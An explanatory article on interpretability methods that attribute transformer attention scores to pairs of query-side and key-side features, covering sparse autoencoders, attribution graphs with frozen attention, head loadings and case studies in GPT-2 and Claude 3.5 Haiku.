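# Attributing attention scores to query-side and key-side features

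## What an attention score is and why circuit tracing left it unexplained

Mechanistic interpretability tries to describe the computations inside trained neural networks in terms a person can follow. Much of the field's work concerns transformers, the networks behind today's large language models. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position. Components called attention heads move information from one position to another. A head first computes a number for each pair of positions, called the attention score, and these scores determine where the information comes from. Attributing an attention score means splitting it into parts and assigning each part to a pair of things the model represents, one at the query position (the one that attends) and one at the key position (the one attended to).

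Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that an attention score is a single value, which conceals how the two tokens interact. A high score might reflect a match in topic or grammatical role, or a general preference for names.

### The residual stream

Each position's vector starts as the embedding of its token, a learned vector from a lookup table. Every layer then adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. A typical layer has two parts: a set of attention heads, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. In symbols, a layer does this:

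$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{head}_h, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Components add their outputs to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so a later component can cancel an earlier one's output only by adding the negative of that output. At any depth, the residual stream therefore equals the token's embedding plus the outputs of all the components before that point.

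Each head in a layer also adds its own term to the layer's output, independently of the other heads. This is hard to see in standard code, which stacks the heads' results and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head turns the product into a sum with one term per head, so it makes sense to study a single head alone.

### One head, step by step

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Its residual vectors have 768 dimensions, while each head's queries and keys have only 64.

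Take a query position with residual vector $x_q$ and a key position with residual vector $x_k$. The head multiplies the first by its query weights to get a query, $q = W_Q x_q$, and the second by its key weights to get a key, $k = W_K x_k$. Both weight matrices have 64 rows and 768 columns. The attention score is the dot product of the two results, and substitution removes the query and key from the formula altogether:

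$$s_{qk} = q^\top k = (W_Q x_q)^\top (W_K x_k) = x_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_k = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$$

The QK matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, turns two residual vectors into a score. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is a linear function of either vector when the other is fixed. If $x_k$ is the sum of two vectors, the score is the sum of the scores those vectors would produce separately. The same holds for $x_q$. Every attribution method in the following sections starts from this property.

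The QK matrix of a GPT-2 small head is 768 by 768, but its rank is at most 64. This is because $W_Q$ and $W_K$ reduce the query-side and key-side vectors to 64 numbers each before comparing them, and a product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors. At least 704 of the 768 dimensions on each side therefore have no effect on the head's score, so even a strong signal that lies wholly within them does not change where the head attends.

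Real models complicate the formula a little. Queries and keys often include constant offsets, or biases. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, absorb these by appending a 1 to every residual vector and adding one row and one column to the matrix. This restores a single bilinear form, and the bound of 64 still holds. Most models also normalise the residual vector before a head reads it. Elhage and colleagues observe that normalisation is a fixed linear step plus an offset, except for division by a number that varies with the input. On a given prompt, that divisor can be treated as constant. Many newer models also rotate queries and keys according to position, so the matrix in the bilinear form changes with the distance between the two positions.

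The head next converts scores into attention weights. It divides each score by the square root of the head dimension $d$ (here $\sqrt{64} = 8$) and applies the softmax function across all the key positions available to the query:

$$\alpha_{qk} = \frac{\exp(s_{qk}/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j} \exp(s_{qj}/\sqrt{d})}$$

The sum runs over the query position and all earlier positions, because a mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity. Suppose three key positions have scores of 16, 8 and 0. Dividing them by 8 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always add up to 1, so a key position's weight depends on the scores of the other positions as well as its own. Splitting a score into parts therefore does not by itself split the weight.

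What remains is the copying. The head multiplies each key position's residual vector by value weights $W_V$, averages the results according to the attention weights, and multiplies by output weights $W_O$:

$$\text{head}_h(q) = \sum_k \alpha_{qk}\, W_O W_V\, x_k$$

The product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ defines the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from a position once it attends there. Where the head attends depends only on the QK matrix and the residual vectors. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which they run an attention-only model, record every attention weight, and then run the model again using the recorded weights instead of computing them. The second run's output is a linear function of the input tokens, because the softmax was the only nonlinear step left (they set normalisation aside). Freezing the attention patterns in this way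 became central to later work.

### Features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The individual coordinates of a residual vector have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. MLP neurons do have a natural basis, but a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that stand for something the model represents. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives an example from GPT-2 small. The tokens that most directly excite one feature are fragments such as "kowski", "chenko" and "zyk", which suggests that the feature stands for Polish and similar surnames.

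A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a common tool for finding such directions, is a network with one wide hidden layer that learns to approximate an activation $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The encoder computes feature activations $z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the size of $z$, which drives most features to zero on any one input. The reconstruction is never perfect, and the remainder $x - \hat{x}$, called the error term, has no interpretation of its own.

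SAEs describe an activation at one place, but they do not show how an MLP turns earlier features into later ones. Each feature is typically spread over many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder instead predicts the MLP's output from its input, also through a wide layer of sparse features. The influence of one transcoder feature on a later one at the same position is then the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a dot product of two weight vectors, and that dot product is the same on every prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoder features about as interpretable as SAE features. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, they found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

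One position can influence another only through attention, which a transcoder does not replace. To calculate this influence, Dunefsky and colleagues multiply the OV circuit's output by the attention weight, which they take as given.

### Attribution graphs with frozen attention

In *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic scaled this approach up. They trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers, on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. From these they built attribution graphs, each covering one prompt. The nodes of a graph are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, the activation of the source times the strength of the connection. The weights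 of the edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation function.

That sum works only if everything between source and target is linear. Transcoders bypass the MLPs, but normalisation and attention remain. Attention is nonlinear because it multiplies the residual vectors by weights that depend on those same vectors. Ameisen and colleagues solved this by running the model on the prompt, recording the attention weights and normalisation divisors, and treating both as constants. With the error terms added back, the resulting "local replacement model" reproduces the original's activations and outputs exactly on that prompt. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that the edge weights are exact direct effects, conditional on the attention patterns, and leave out any effect a feature has on the patterns themselves.

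The omission can be large. Suppose a head would place a weight of 0.1 on some position, but a feature there matches the query and raises the weight to 0.8. If the OV circuit ignores this feature and copies a different one, the copied feature receives an edge proportional to 0.8, while the feature that raised the weight receives no edge through that head. Ameisen and colleagues suspected something of this kind in one of their own examples, in which the research model is given the N and completes the acronym of the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group". "National" had almost no influence on the output in the graph, and they guessed that its main role was to shape attention.

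Freezing attention patterns can reasonably be defended because it divides the study of a transformer into two stages, first what the model does given its attention patterns and then why it has those patterns. Researchers can make progress on the first stage alone. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose case studies in which attention was not central. Their successes are therefore weak evidence about prompts where attention is central, and they call their graphs "essentially useless" for many such prompts.

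### The multiple-choice prompt

In one counterexample, Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It answers "B". In the attribution graph, the token "B" in the list of options and a feature that is active on the tokens after "(B)" both lead to a feature that promotes saying "B", which leads to the output.

The graph correctly shows that the model copied "B", but not why a head attended to B rather than A or C. A model that recognised 1945 as the right year and a model that habitually picks the middle option could produce the same edge from "B", because they could differ only in their attention scores, which the graph takes as fixed. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues say that the interesting logic in multiple-choice questions lies in the choice of which answer to attend to. They name the formation of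 attention patterns as the core remaining problem in understanding attention.

Ameisen and colleagues did get further by hand. They found three features that fire on the correct option of multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial part in the answer. That suggested a head which seeks out whichever option carries a "correct answer" feature. They also allowed for a rival explanation, in which the model tags "B" and "1945" with a shared marker and uses it to attend straight back to the letter. The graph could not decide between them. (Later work on feature pairs did find heads that respond to the "correct answer" features.)

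Circuit tracing failed in the same way on a simpler prompt, which mentions a visit to "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after a second "Aunt". The model supplies "Sally", but the graph essentially shows only that "Sally" occurred earlier. Elhage and colleagues had already explained this behaviour in tiny models in 2021 by showing that certain heads attend to a token because the token before it matches the current one. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might even count as a regression in this case.

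Circuit tracing also leaves a gap on the OV side. An edge between two positions gives only the total over every route that information could take between them, through single heads and through chains of heads in successive layers. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) note in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers in between. With 12 heads per layer, a signal has 13 options at each layer (any one of the heads, or none), which makes 2,197 combinations over three layers.

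Freezing attention is still common, partly because it takes less computation and partly because some questions hardly depend on how attention scores arise. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used frozen attention in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters to study how a planned word such as "accountant" leads a model to write "an" before it. The planning features they tested are active at the same position where the model picks the article. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also freezes attention in models that read images. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) does so in image generators, where frozen attention also links the text of the prompt to the picture. Public tools have begun to cover attention scores. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, now offers graphs for one small Qwen model with separate attention nodes and a breakdown of their query-key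 interactions.

To fully explain a step like the one in the multiple-choice prompt, we need to know which head carried the information and why that head attended where it did. The second question depends on the attention score, which is bilinear and so can be attributed to pairs of features, one from the query position and one from the key position. Ameisen and colleagues noted this in 2025, but they also noted that with around a hundred active features at each position, a single score of a single head splits into about ten thousand pairs.

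## Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

A sparse autoencoder for the residual stream supplies the pieces of an attention score. With the decoder bias and the error term written out, the vectors at the query and key positions are

$$x_q = \sum_i a_i d_i + b + \varepsilon_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j c_j d_j + b + \varepsilon_k$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $a_i$ and $c_j$ are activations at the query and key positions, $b$ is the decoder bias, and the two $\varepsilon$ terms are the errors. Because the score is bilinear, every component on the query side meets every component on the key side once:

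$$s_{qk} = \sum_{i,j} a_i c_j\, d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j + \sum_i a_i\, d_i^\top W_{QK}\, b + \sum_j c_j\, b^\top W_{QK}\, d_j + b^\top W_{QK}\, b + E$$

Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions. Each term in the first sum corresponds to a pair of features and is the product of their activations and a coefficient, $d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j$, which depends only on the weights of the head and the SAE. A large positive term means that one feature is active at the query position, another is active at the key position, and the head's weights raise the score for that pair.

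Other terms pair a feature with the bias. When the bias is on the query side and the feature is on the key side, the term raises or lowers the score of any position where that feature is active, whatever the query position represents. Pairing the bias with itself gives a single number that involves no features. Finally, $E$ collects every product with an error on at least one side, and nobody can interpret those terms directly.

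With 100 active features on each side, the attention score splits into 10,000 terms for pairs of features, 200 that pair a feature with a bias, one that pairs the two biases, and 203 that involve an error.

### Linearising the normalisation layer

The expansion assumes that the head multiplies the residual vectors directly, but in most models a normalisation layer comes first. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, rescales each coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned offset $\beta$. If $P$ is the matrix that subtracts the average and $G$ is the diagonal matrix of learned factors, then

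$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\, G P x + \beta$$

Everything here is linear apart from the offset and the divisor $\sigma(x)$, and the divisor becomes a constant if it is fixed at its recorded value for each position. The layer then transforms each feature direction separately, into $G P d_i / \sigma_q$ on the query side or $G P d_j / \sigma_k$ on the key side. The errors change in the same way. The offset belongs to no feature, so Kamath and colleagues fold it into the bias, which becomes $G P b / \sigma_q + \beta$ for the query. The expansion then holds with the transformed vectors in place of the originals.

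Attribution graphs freeze the divisors in the same way, which introduces no error on the recorded prompt. But the divisor depends on the whole vector, so a strong feature that matches nothing on the other side still makes the vector longer and shrinks every other term, and no entry in the expansion records that effect. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, give a general rule that any function of the form $f(x) = W(x)x + b$ splits into contributions if one holds $W(x)$ constant. They concede that the result is "nothing but trivial" unless one also explains $W(x)$ or shows that it hardly varies. The expansion of the score partly explains the attention weights, but we can only assume that the divisor hardly varies.

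### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary". The query position is the second "Mary" and the key position is "Sue". Two features are active at each position, with their activations shown in brackets.

| | Key: "token after Mary" (1.5) | Key: "aunt or uncle's name" (2) | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary" (2) | 2 × 1.5 × 1.0 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 | 3.4 |
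| Query: "aunt or uncle's name" (1) | 1 × 1.5 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Column total | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

The third number in each product is the coefficient from the weights. The terms with a bias but no error add 0.5, and the terms with an error add 0.3, so the score is 5.8.

Kamath and colleagues list the terms, including negative ones, in order of magnitude. Here the pair "Mary" with "token after Mary" comes first and supplies about half of the score, and the pair of aunt-or-uncle features comes second. A real list can have thousands of entries, many of them small. One way to shorten it is to sum over one side, which gives the row and column totals in the table. (A full row total would also include the feature's products with the key-side bias and error, which the example lumps together.) Row totals also take little compute, because one can calculate $W_{QK}\,x_k$ once and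 take its dot product with each query feature, without computing any pairs.

The row total for "Mary", 3.4, is how much the score would fall if that feature were deleted from the query and everything else, including the divisor, stayed the same. Adding a row total to a column total does not generally give the effect of deleting both features. Deleting "Mary" from the query and "token after Mary" from the key lowers the score by 3.4, not 6.4, because the column's only nonzero term is already in the row. Totals can also mislead when terms cancel. A query feature whose only nonzero terms are +3 and −3 has a row total of zero, although it takes part in two of the strongest interactions in the table.

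The table also shows why one match may not be enough to describe a head. If the head compared a single property, every entry would be a number for its row multiplied by a number for its column. The table would then have rank one, and the rows for "Mary" and "aunt or uncle's name" would be proportional. Instead, almost all of the first row's total is in the first column, and all of the second row's is in the second. The determinant is 3.0 × 1.6 − 0.4 × 0 = 4.8, which is not zero, so the rank is two and two independent matches raise the same score. Kamath and colleagues saw this pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku, on the real prompt that the example imitates.

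### What is exact and what depends on a choice

The terms add up to the score for any dictionary, even one made of random directions, because the error terms include whatever the dictionary misses. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the features are the right ones.

The split depends on the dictionary. Suppose another SAE, trained on the same activations, has a single feature for "an aunt called Mary" where the first had two, and its direction is exactly the sum of the two old contributions. The table now has one query-side row, with entries of 3.0 and 2.0, so its rank cannot exceed one, even though the model and the score of 5.8 are unchanged. The claim that two independent matches drive the score is therefore about a particular set of features. Defending it requires showing that those features activate separately on other prompts, such as ones with an "Uncle Tom" or a Mary who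 is not an aunt.

The bias convention also affects how the score is divided among the terms. Suppose the second SAE's bias includes a background activation of 0.5 for "Mary", so that only 1.5 remains for the feature. The top pair falls from 3.0 to 2.25, the term of 0.4 falls to 0.3, and the bias terms grow from 0.5 to 1.35, but the total is still 5.8. Ge and colleagues removed the decoder bias from their SAEs to simplify circuit analysis, so their features and error terms have to absorb whatever is constant in the activations.

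A larger choice is what to decompose. One can train an SAE on the residual stream just before the head, or decompose the output of every earlier component and add up the pieces. Ge and colleagues trained both kinds of SAE on GPT-2 small and report how many features are active on an average token. For a head in layer 5 (counting from zero), the figures for the five earlier attention layers and five earlier MLPs add up to about 560 active features per position, or more than 300,000 pairs. The residual-stream SAE at the same point has only about 60 active features, or some 3,600 pairs. Both sets of pairs sum to the same score. The larger set is harder to read, but it shows which layer wrote each feature.

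The errors are sizeable. The residual-stream SAE before layer 5 explains about 91% of the variance, and the one before layer 11 about 86%. Because variance scales with the square of length, a missing 9% corresponds to an error vector about 30% as long as a typical deviation from the mean. The effect on a given head depends on the error's direction. A head in GPT-2 small ignores at least 704 of the 768 dimensions, so most of the error might lie in dimensions that don't affect the score, or it might lie in the 64 that can. We can't tell which from the overall reconstruction quality, but we can measure the effect on a particular score by computing $E$, which is easy to do.

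### Tables read from the weights alone

The coefficient $d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j$ does not depend on the prompt, so computing it for every pair of features in the dictionary gives a table of what a head could respond to in general. In the invented example, the table's entries are 1.0, 0.1, 0 and 0.8, and "Mary" with "token after Mary" always ranks first. The activation-weighted terms can rank the pairs differently. If the query activations were 0.5 for "Mary" and 2 for "aunt or uncle's name", the terms for the two matches would be 0.75 and 3.2, reversing the order.

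Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, built such tables for two sizes of Gemma 2 and for Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each pair of features from one layer for every attention head in the next. Without a prompt there is no recorded divisor, so they passed each feature direction through the normalisation layer as if it were the entire residual vector. They acknowledge that this differs from what the model does in context.

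Some of their results reflect the architecture. They counted "query specialists", features whose ten highest-scoring key features would receive more than 95% of the attention in some head if the softmax were taken over all features. They also counted "key hubs", features that would receive more than 25% of the attention, on average, from the ten query features that attend to them most. In both Gemma models, these counts rise and fall with a period of two layers, which matches Gemma 2's alternation between local and full attention. The counts show no such pattern in Llama 3.1, which does not alternate between the two.

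The average scores are harder to interpret. In Gemma they are negative in early and late layers and positive in the middle, while in Llama they are negative almost everywhere. Liu and Deng point out that adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the softmax output, so the sign need not mean anything. An average over the whole dictionary also gives pairs that never appear together the same weight as pairs that appear together all the time. The competition among features is artificial too, because in a real prompt positions compete, and each position carries many features at once.

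Liu and Deng tested their specialists in the running model. They deleted each flagged feature on the text that activates it most strongly and measured the change in the flagged head's attention. For comparison, they deleted another feature that was active at the same position and whose direction had a matching length. Across 35 sets of up to 100 comparisons, the median effect of a query specialist was between 43 and 2,161 times as large as that of the comparison feature, and for key hubs it was 9 to 37 times as large. This is strong evidence that the weights can be used to find features that influence attention. It is weaker evidence about the individual entries of the tables, because deleting a feature removes its whole row or column.

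### Early uses in Othello and GPT-2

Feature pairs were used well before they became part of attribution graphs. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) applied them to a transformer with 1.2 million parameters that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. One head in layer 1 attends to the opponent's moves. For the score between two successive moves, the pairs that contributed most combined features and position embeddings marking the query move as black with others marking the key move as white, so the head appears to work by comparing colours. Even in this small model, about 1,000 features were active at each position, giving around a million pairs for each score. He, Ge and colleagues also noted that they could explain individual scores but not their relative strength, which the softmax uses.

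Ge and colleagues, an overlapping team, moved to GPT-2 small a few months later. They first traced an output back through the OV circuits and transcoders with the attention weights fixed, then picked the attention scores that mattered and split those into pairs of features. They could then repeat the procedure, starting from the features in the largest pairs.

Ge and colleagues' clearest case is a sentence that contains "WebM" twice. At the second "Web" the model predicts "M", and a head in layer 5 copies it from the first occurrence. The expansion shows that the head attends there because of the top pairs, which pair a "Web" feature on the query side with a key-side feature that stands for "the previous token was Web". They traced that second feature to a head in layer 2 that attends to the preceding token. A graph with frozen attention leaves out this step.

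Ge and colleagues also found a head in layer 1 that attends to opening and closing square brackets whatever the current token is, and helps to build features that are active inside brackets. They attribute its attention mainly to a constant bias vector that interacts with the bracket features on the key side. A list of only feature pairs would not include this interaction.

Both examples come from a handful of inputs, and neither includes a measurement of how much of the score the named pairs explain. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reports such a measurement for a different task. In sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", GPT-2 small has to produce the name that occurs only once. A late head copies that name, and earlier heads influence where the late head attends. Kissane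 and colleagues followed one route, in which head 6 of layer 8 carries features from the attention output of layer 5 into the query of head 9 in layer 9. They then split this route's contribution to the score into pairs of features, with the second name as the key position.

A few pairs dominated. Their query-side features represented "a repeated name that came before 'and'" or "a repeated name that came after 'and'", and their two key-side features represented names that follow "and". These pairs raised the second name's score when it was the right answer and lowered it when it was the repeated name. Earlier work had described the heads in the middle of this route as suppressing the repeated name, so it was a new finding that they sometimes promote the right name instead.

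Over 100 prompts, eight pairs of features accounted for 62% of the variance in the terms, while all the terms with an error on either side accounted for about 15%. Eight pairs is very few for a sum with so many possible terms, but the result covers one route into one head on a very uniform set of sentences. Kissane and colleagues chose that route because others had already worked out the circuit by hand.

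### Turning pairs into rules

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) asked whether feature pairs could describe a head across all inputs, not just one prompt. They trained a separate SAE with 2,048 features on the output of each head in GPT-2 small, and took the input features from a public residual-stream SAE with 24,576 features. They aimed to use the input features at the query position and at earlier positions to predict when an output feature would be active.

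A dictionary of that size allows about 604 million pairs. To narrow them down, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 key features that would most strongly promote the output feature if the head copied them. For each key feature, they took the 100 query features with the largest coefficients in the QK matrix, which left 10,000 pairs. They ranked the pairs in two ways, by the product of the two weights and by how sensitive the output feature is to each pair, as measured on a small set of texts.

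Each surviving pair becomes a "skip-gram" rule, which predicts that the output feature is active if the query feature is active now and the key feature appeared anywhere earlier. For example, "If" followed later by "then" largely describes one feature in the first layer. Friedman and colleagues tested the rules on 100 randomly chosen output features per head. They report that around 100 rules describe most features well, with poorer results in higher layers. The sensitivity ranking found more of the true cases with fewer rules than the weight ranking did, but it also produced more false positives.

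The test is lenient. The positive examples are the texts that activate a feature most strongly and the negative ones are random texts, so few negative examples closely resemble the positive ones. A set of rules that never predicts anything also gets a perfect precision score. The rules use only whether a feature is active, not how strongly, and leave out the errors.

Skip-gram rules leave out distractors, features that attract the same query more strongly without promoting the output and so draw attention away. For example, one feature is active at the end of web addresses, where "com" attends back to "://", but is inactive if "twitter" appears in the text. The coefficient is 0.097 for "com" with "twitter" and 0.079 for "com" with "://", but copying "twitter" has a slightly negative effect on the output feature. Friedman and colleagues found such distractors for over a quarter of features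 even in the first layer.

Some of these may not matter in practice, since a dictionary of 24,576 features is likely to contain one that meets the definition by chance. In ordinary text, between 5% and 25% of the examples that fit a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor. Friedman and colleagues therefore inserted distractor words into texts and found that the output feature weakened as they added more copies. Any inserted word takes some attention, so a comparison with neutral words would strengthen the evidence. Still, the result shows that a pair with a large positive term can lose attention to another position with a larger score. They also found a few features that depend on counts, such as one that strengthens the more often "games" has appeared.

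Friedman and colleagues name two assumptions that may fail. Their rules need only one pair of features, but a real score sums the contributions of many pairs. A negative term from positional features could outweigh a match between "If" and "then" when the words are far apart. Their search also starts from key features that would be useful for a head to copy, which may not be the ones that attract its attention. In the World War II question, the head copies the letter "B" but may attend to that option because of a "correct answer" feature, which the search could miss.

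## Using feature pairs in attribution graphs

A list of feature pairs explains the score that one head gives to one pair of positions. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so on a prompt of 30 tokens it computes 66,960 scores, and most of them have little bearing on the output. An attribution graph can help identify the most relevant scores. Its edges show which transfers of information mattered, but a standard graph does not show which heads carried each edge. In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic added this information by working out how much each head contributed to an edge. They then used QK attributions to explain why the main heads attended where they did.

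### Why a transcoder graph hides the heads

In a graph built from transcoders, an edge can run from a feature in one layer to a feature many layers later, and every attention layer in between can move information. With the attention patterns frozen, an attention layer is a fixed linear map that keeps what is already in the residual stream and adds the output of each head. If $A_{\ell,h}$ stands for what head $h$ in layer $\ell$ adds and $I$ for the identity, the map across $L$ layers of $H$ heads is

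$$\Big(I + \sum_{h=1}^{H} A_{L,h}\Big) \cdots \Big(I + \sum_{h=1}^{H} A_{2,h}\Big)\Big(I + \sum_{h=1}^{H} A_{1,h}\Big)$$

Multiplying this out gives one path for every way of choosing a term from each bracket, or $(H+1)^L$ in all. With 12 heads per layer, there are 2,197 paths across three layers and about 138 billion across ten. Cross-layer transcoders do not remove this problem, because several attention layers can still lie between two of their features.

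The total over all paths takes little computation, since a program can apply the brackets to a vector one at a time. This is how attribution graphs get their edge weights. Dividing the total among the paths takes much more computation.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) measures a single head's share of an edge without listing paths. It computes the edge once as usual and once with the head blocked, and takes the difference. These shares overlap, because a path through two heads disappears when either of them is blocked. Suppose an edge of 1.0 consists of 0.6 that passes through head A alone and 0.4 that passes through A and then B. Head A's share is 1.0 and head B's is 0.4, so the shares add up to 1.4, more than the edge itself.

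The calculation is also slow, taking several hours per graph on GPT-2. Draye and colleagues cut this to minutes by training GPT-2 further with a penalty on attention, until it used only 0.22% of its possible connections between positions. Its prediction loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50. Most connections in the new model contribute exactly nothing, so the program can skip them. But the resulting graph describes the retrained model, and on two standard tasks, only 40–50% of the most important heads were the same before and after the extra training.

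### Limiting each edge to one attention step

Kamath and colleagues changed the graph rather than the model. If there are features at every layer, an edge never has to cross more than one attention layer, and a longer route appears as a chain of edges with a visible feature at each step. Several heads in the same layer can still carry one edge, but their contributions add up. The team tried three ways of building such a graph.

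One approach was to replace attention layers with multi-token transcoders, which Jermyn and colleagues had developed a few months earlier. Each feature in a multi-token transcoder has an encoder that computes an activation at the source position, a learned mixture of the layer's attention patterns that moves this activation to other positions, and a decoder that writes the result there. The mixture weights are the same on every prompt, so they show which heads the feature relies on.

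Another approach was to train an SAE on the output of each attention layer and add its features to a graph of transcoder features. Jermyn and colleagues had found such graphs only moderately helpful, because the added features often resembled features already in the graph. Unlike the features of a multi-token transcoder, the SAE features have no fixed link to particular heads.

Kamath and colleagues chose a third option, taking all the features from residual-stream SAEs at every layer and using gradients to compute the edges between adjacent layers. With the other two options, errors accumulated in the residual stream from layer to layer, and error nodes came to dominate the attributions. A residual-stream SAE reconstructs the whole vector at each layer, so it does not build on the errors of earlier reconstructions.

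With this choice, the new graphs explain more about attention than the old ones did, but they are less reliable about what the MLPs do within a position. An MLP's influence between transcoder features is linear, with the same weights on every prompt. Influence between residual-stream features passes through the original MLP instead, and a gradient gives only the MLP's slope at the current input. For example, a neuron that outputs zero for any negative input and currently receives −0.1 has a slope of zero, so the edge shows no influence through it, although a slightly larger input would switch it on. Kamath and colleagues warn that attributions through MLPs may therefore be uninterpretable or hold only very close to the prompt in question.

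### Head loadings

An edge between two features in adjacent layers has three parts, which pass through the attention heads, the MLP and the residual connection that carries the vector forward unchanged. Let the source feature have activation $a_s$ and decoder direction $v_s$ at position $p_s$, and let the target feature have activation $a_t$ and direction $v_t$ at position $p_t$. The attention part is

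$$\sum_{h} a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\big)\, \alpha^h_{p_t p_s}$$

where the sum runs over the heads in the layer between the two features. Each term is the head loading of one head. The product $a_s v_s$ is what the source feature contributes to the residual stream, and $W_O^h W_V^h$ turns it into what the head would write if it gave the source position all of its attention. The dot product with $v_t$ measures how much of that output lies along the target feature's direction. The attention weight $\alpha^h_{p_t p_s}$ scales the result by how much the head actually attended from the target position to the source position. The target's activation $a_t$ is the same for every head, so it changes the size of the loadings but not their proportions.

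With invented numbers, let $a_s$ be 2 and $a_t$ be 3:

| Head | Match through the OV circuit | Attention weight | Head loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.40 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.54 |
| C | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.60 |
| Total | | | 2.34 |

Head A's loading is larger than the total because head C contributes negatively. Head B would turn the source into the target more strongly than head A does, but it hardly attends to the source position. The table doesn't show why head A attended there and head B hardly did. We can investigate this with the two heads' QK attributions.

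The formula uses the target's decoder direction, whereas a transcoder graph would use the target's encoder weights. Kamath and colleagues justify this on the grounds that a transcoder's encoder is part of a replacement for the model, while an SAE's encoder is only a tool for finding out which features are active. A loading thus measures how much a head wrote in the feature's decoder direction, which may differ from how much the head's output contributed to the feature's activation in the encoder.

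To investigate an edge between two positions, a researcher selects the heads with the largest loadings and lists their QK attributions at those positions. To test the resulting explanation, Kamath and colleagues scale a feature up or down, which they call steering, but only where the selected heads compute their queries or keys. The values that the heads copy stay the same, so any effect has to start with a change in attention.

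### Induction with "Aunt Sally"

Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Completing a repeated sequence like this is called induction. The original graph did not show why the model attended to the first "Sally".

In the new graph, a small set of heads carried the edges from "Sally" features at that position to features that promote saying "Sally" at the second "Aunt". According to their QK attributions, these heads favour both tokens with features for names in general and tokens with features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads at "Sally", the model still predicted names for aunts, but generic ones instead of "Sally".

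This is good evidence that the key-side features matter for the attention behind this prediction. However, the prompt contains only one name, so it cannot show which name the heads would attend to if both an Aunt Sally and an Uncle Tom were present.

To get this result, Kamath and colleagues had to steer roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, which would be about 4 to 14 heads in a model the size of GPT-2 small. They suspect that other heads compensate: when one head stops attending to a position, a head in a later layer starts attending there. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't steering, they could get the same effect by steering fewer than half as many heads.

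Freezing the other heads blocks all their reactions, including any that would have strengthened the intervention. Since the intervention became more effective, the reactions that opposed it must have been stronger than those that helped it. This result fits the compensation hypothesis but does not identify the heads responsible, and Kamath and colleagues left a closer study for later. The result also limits what we can infer from a head loading. A large loading means that a head carried information on this run, but the model might produce the same output without that head.

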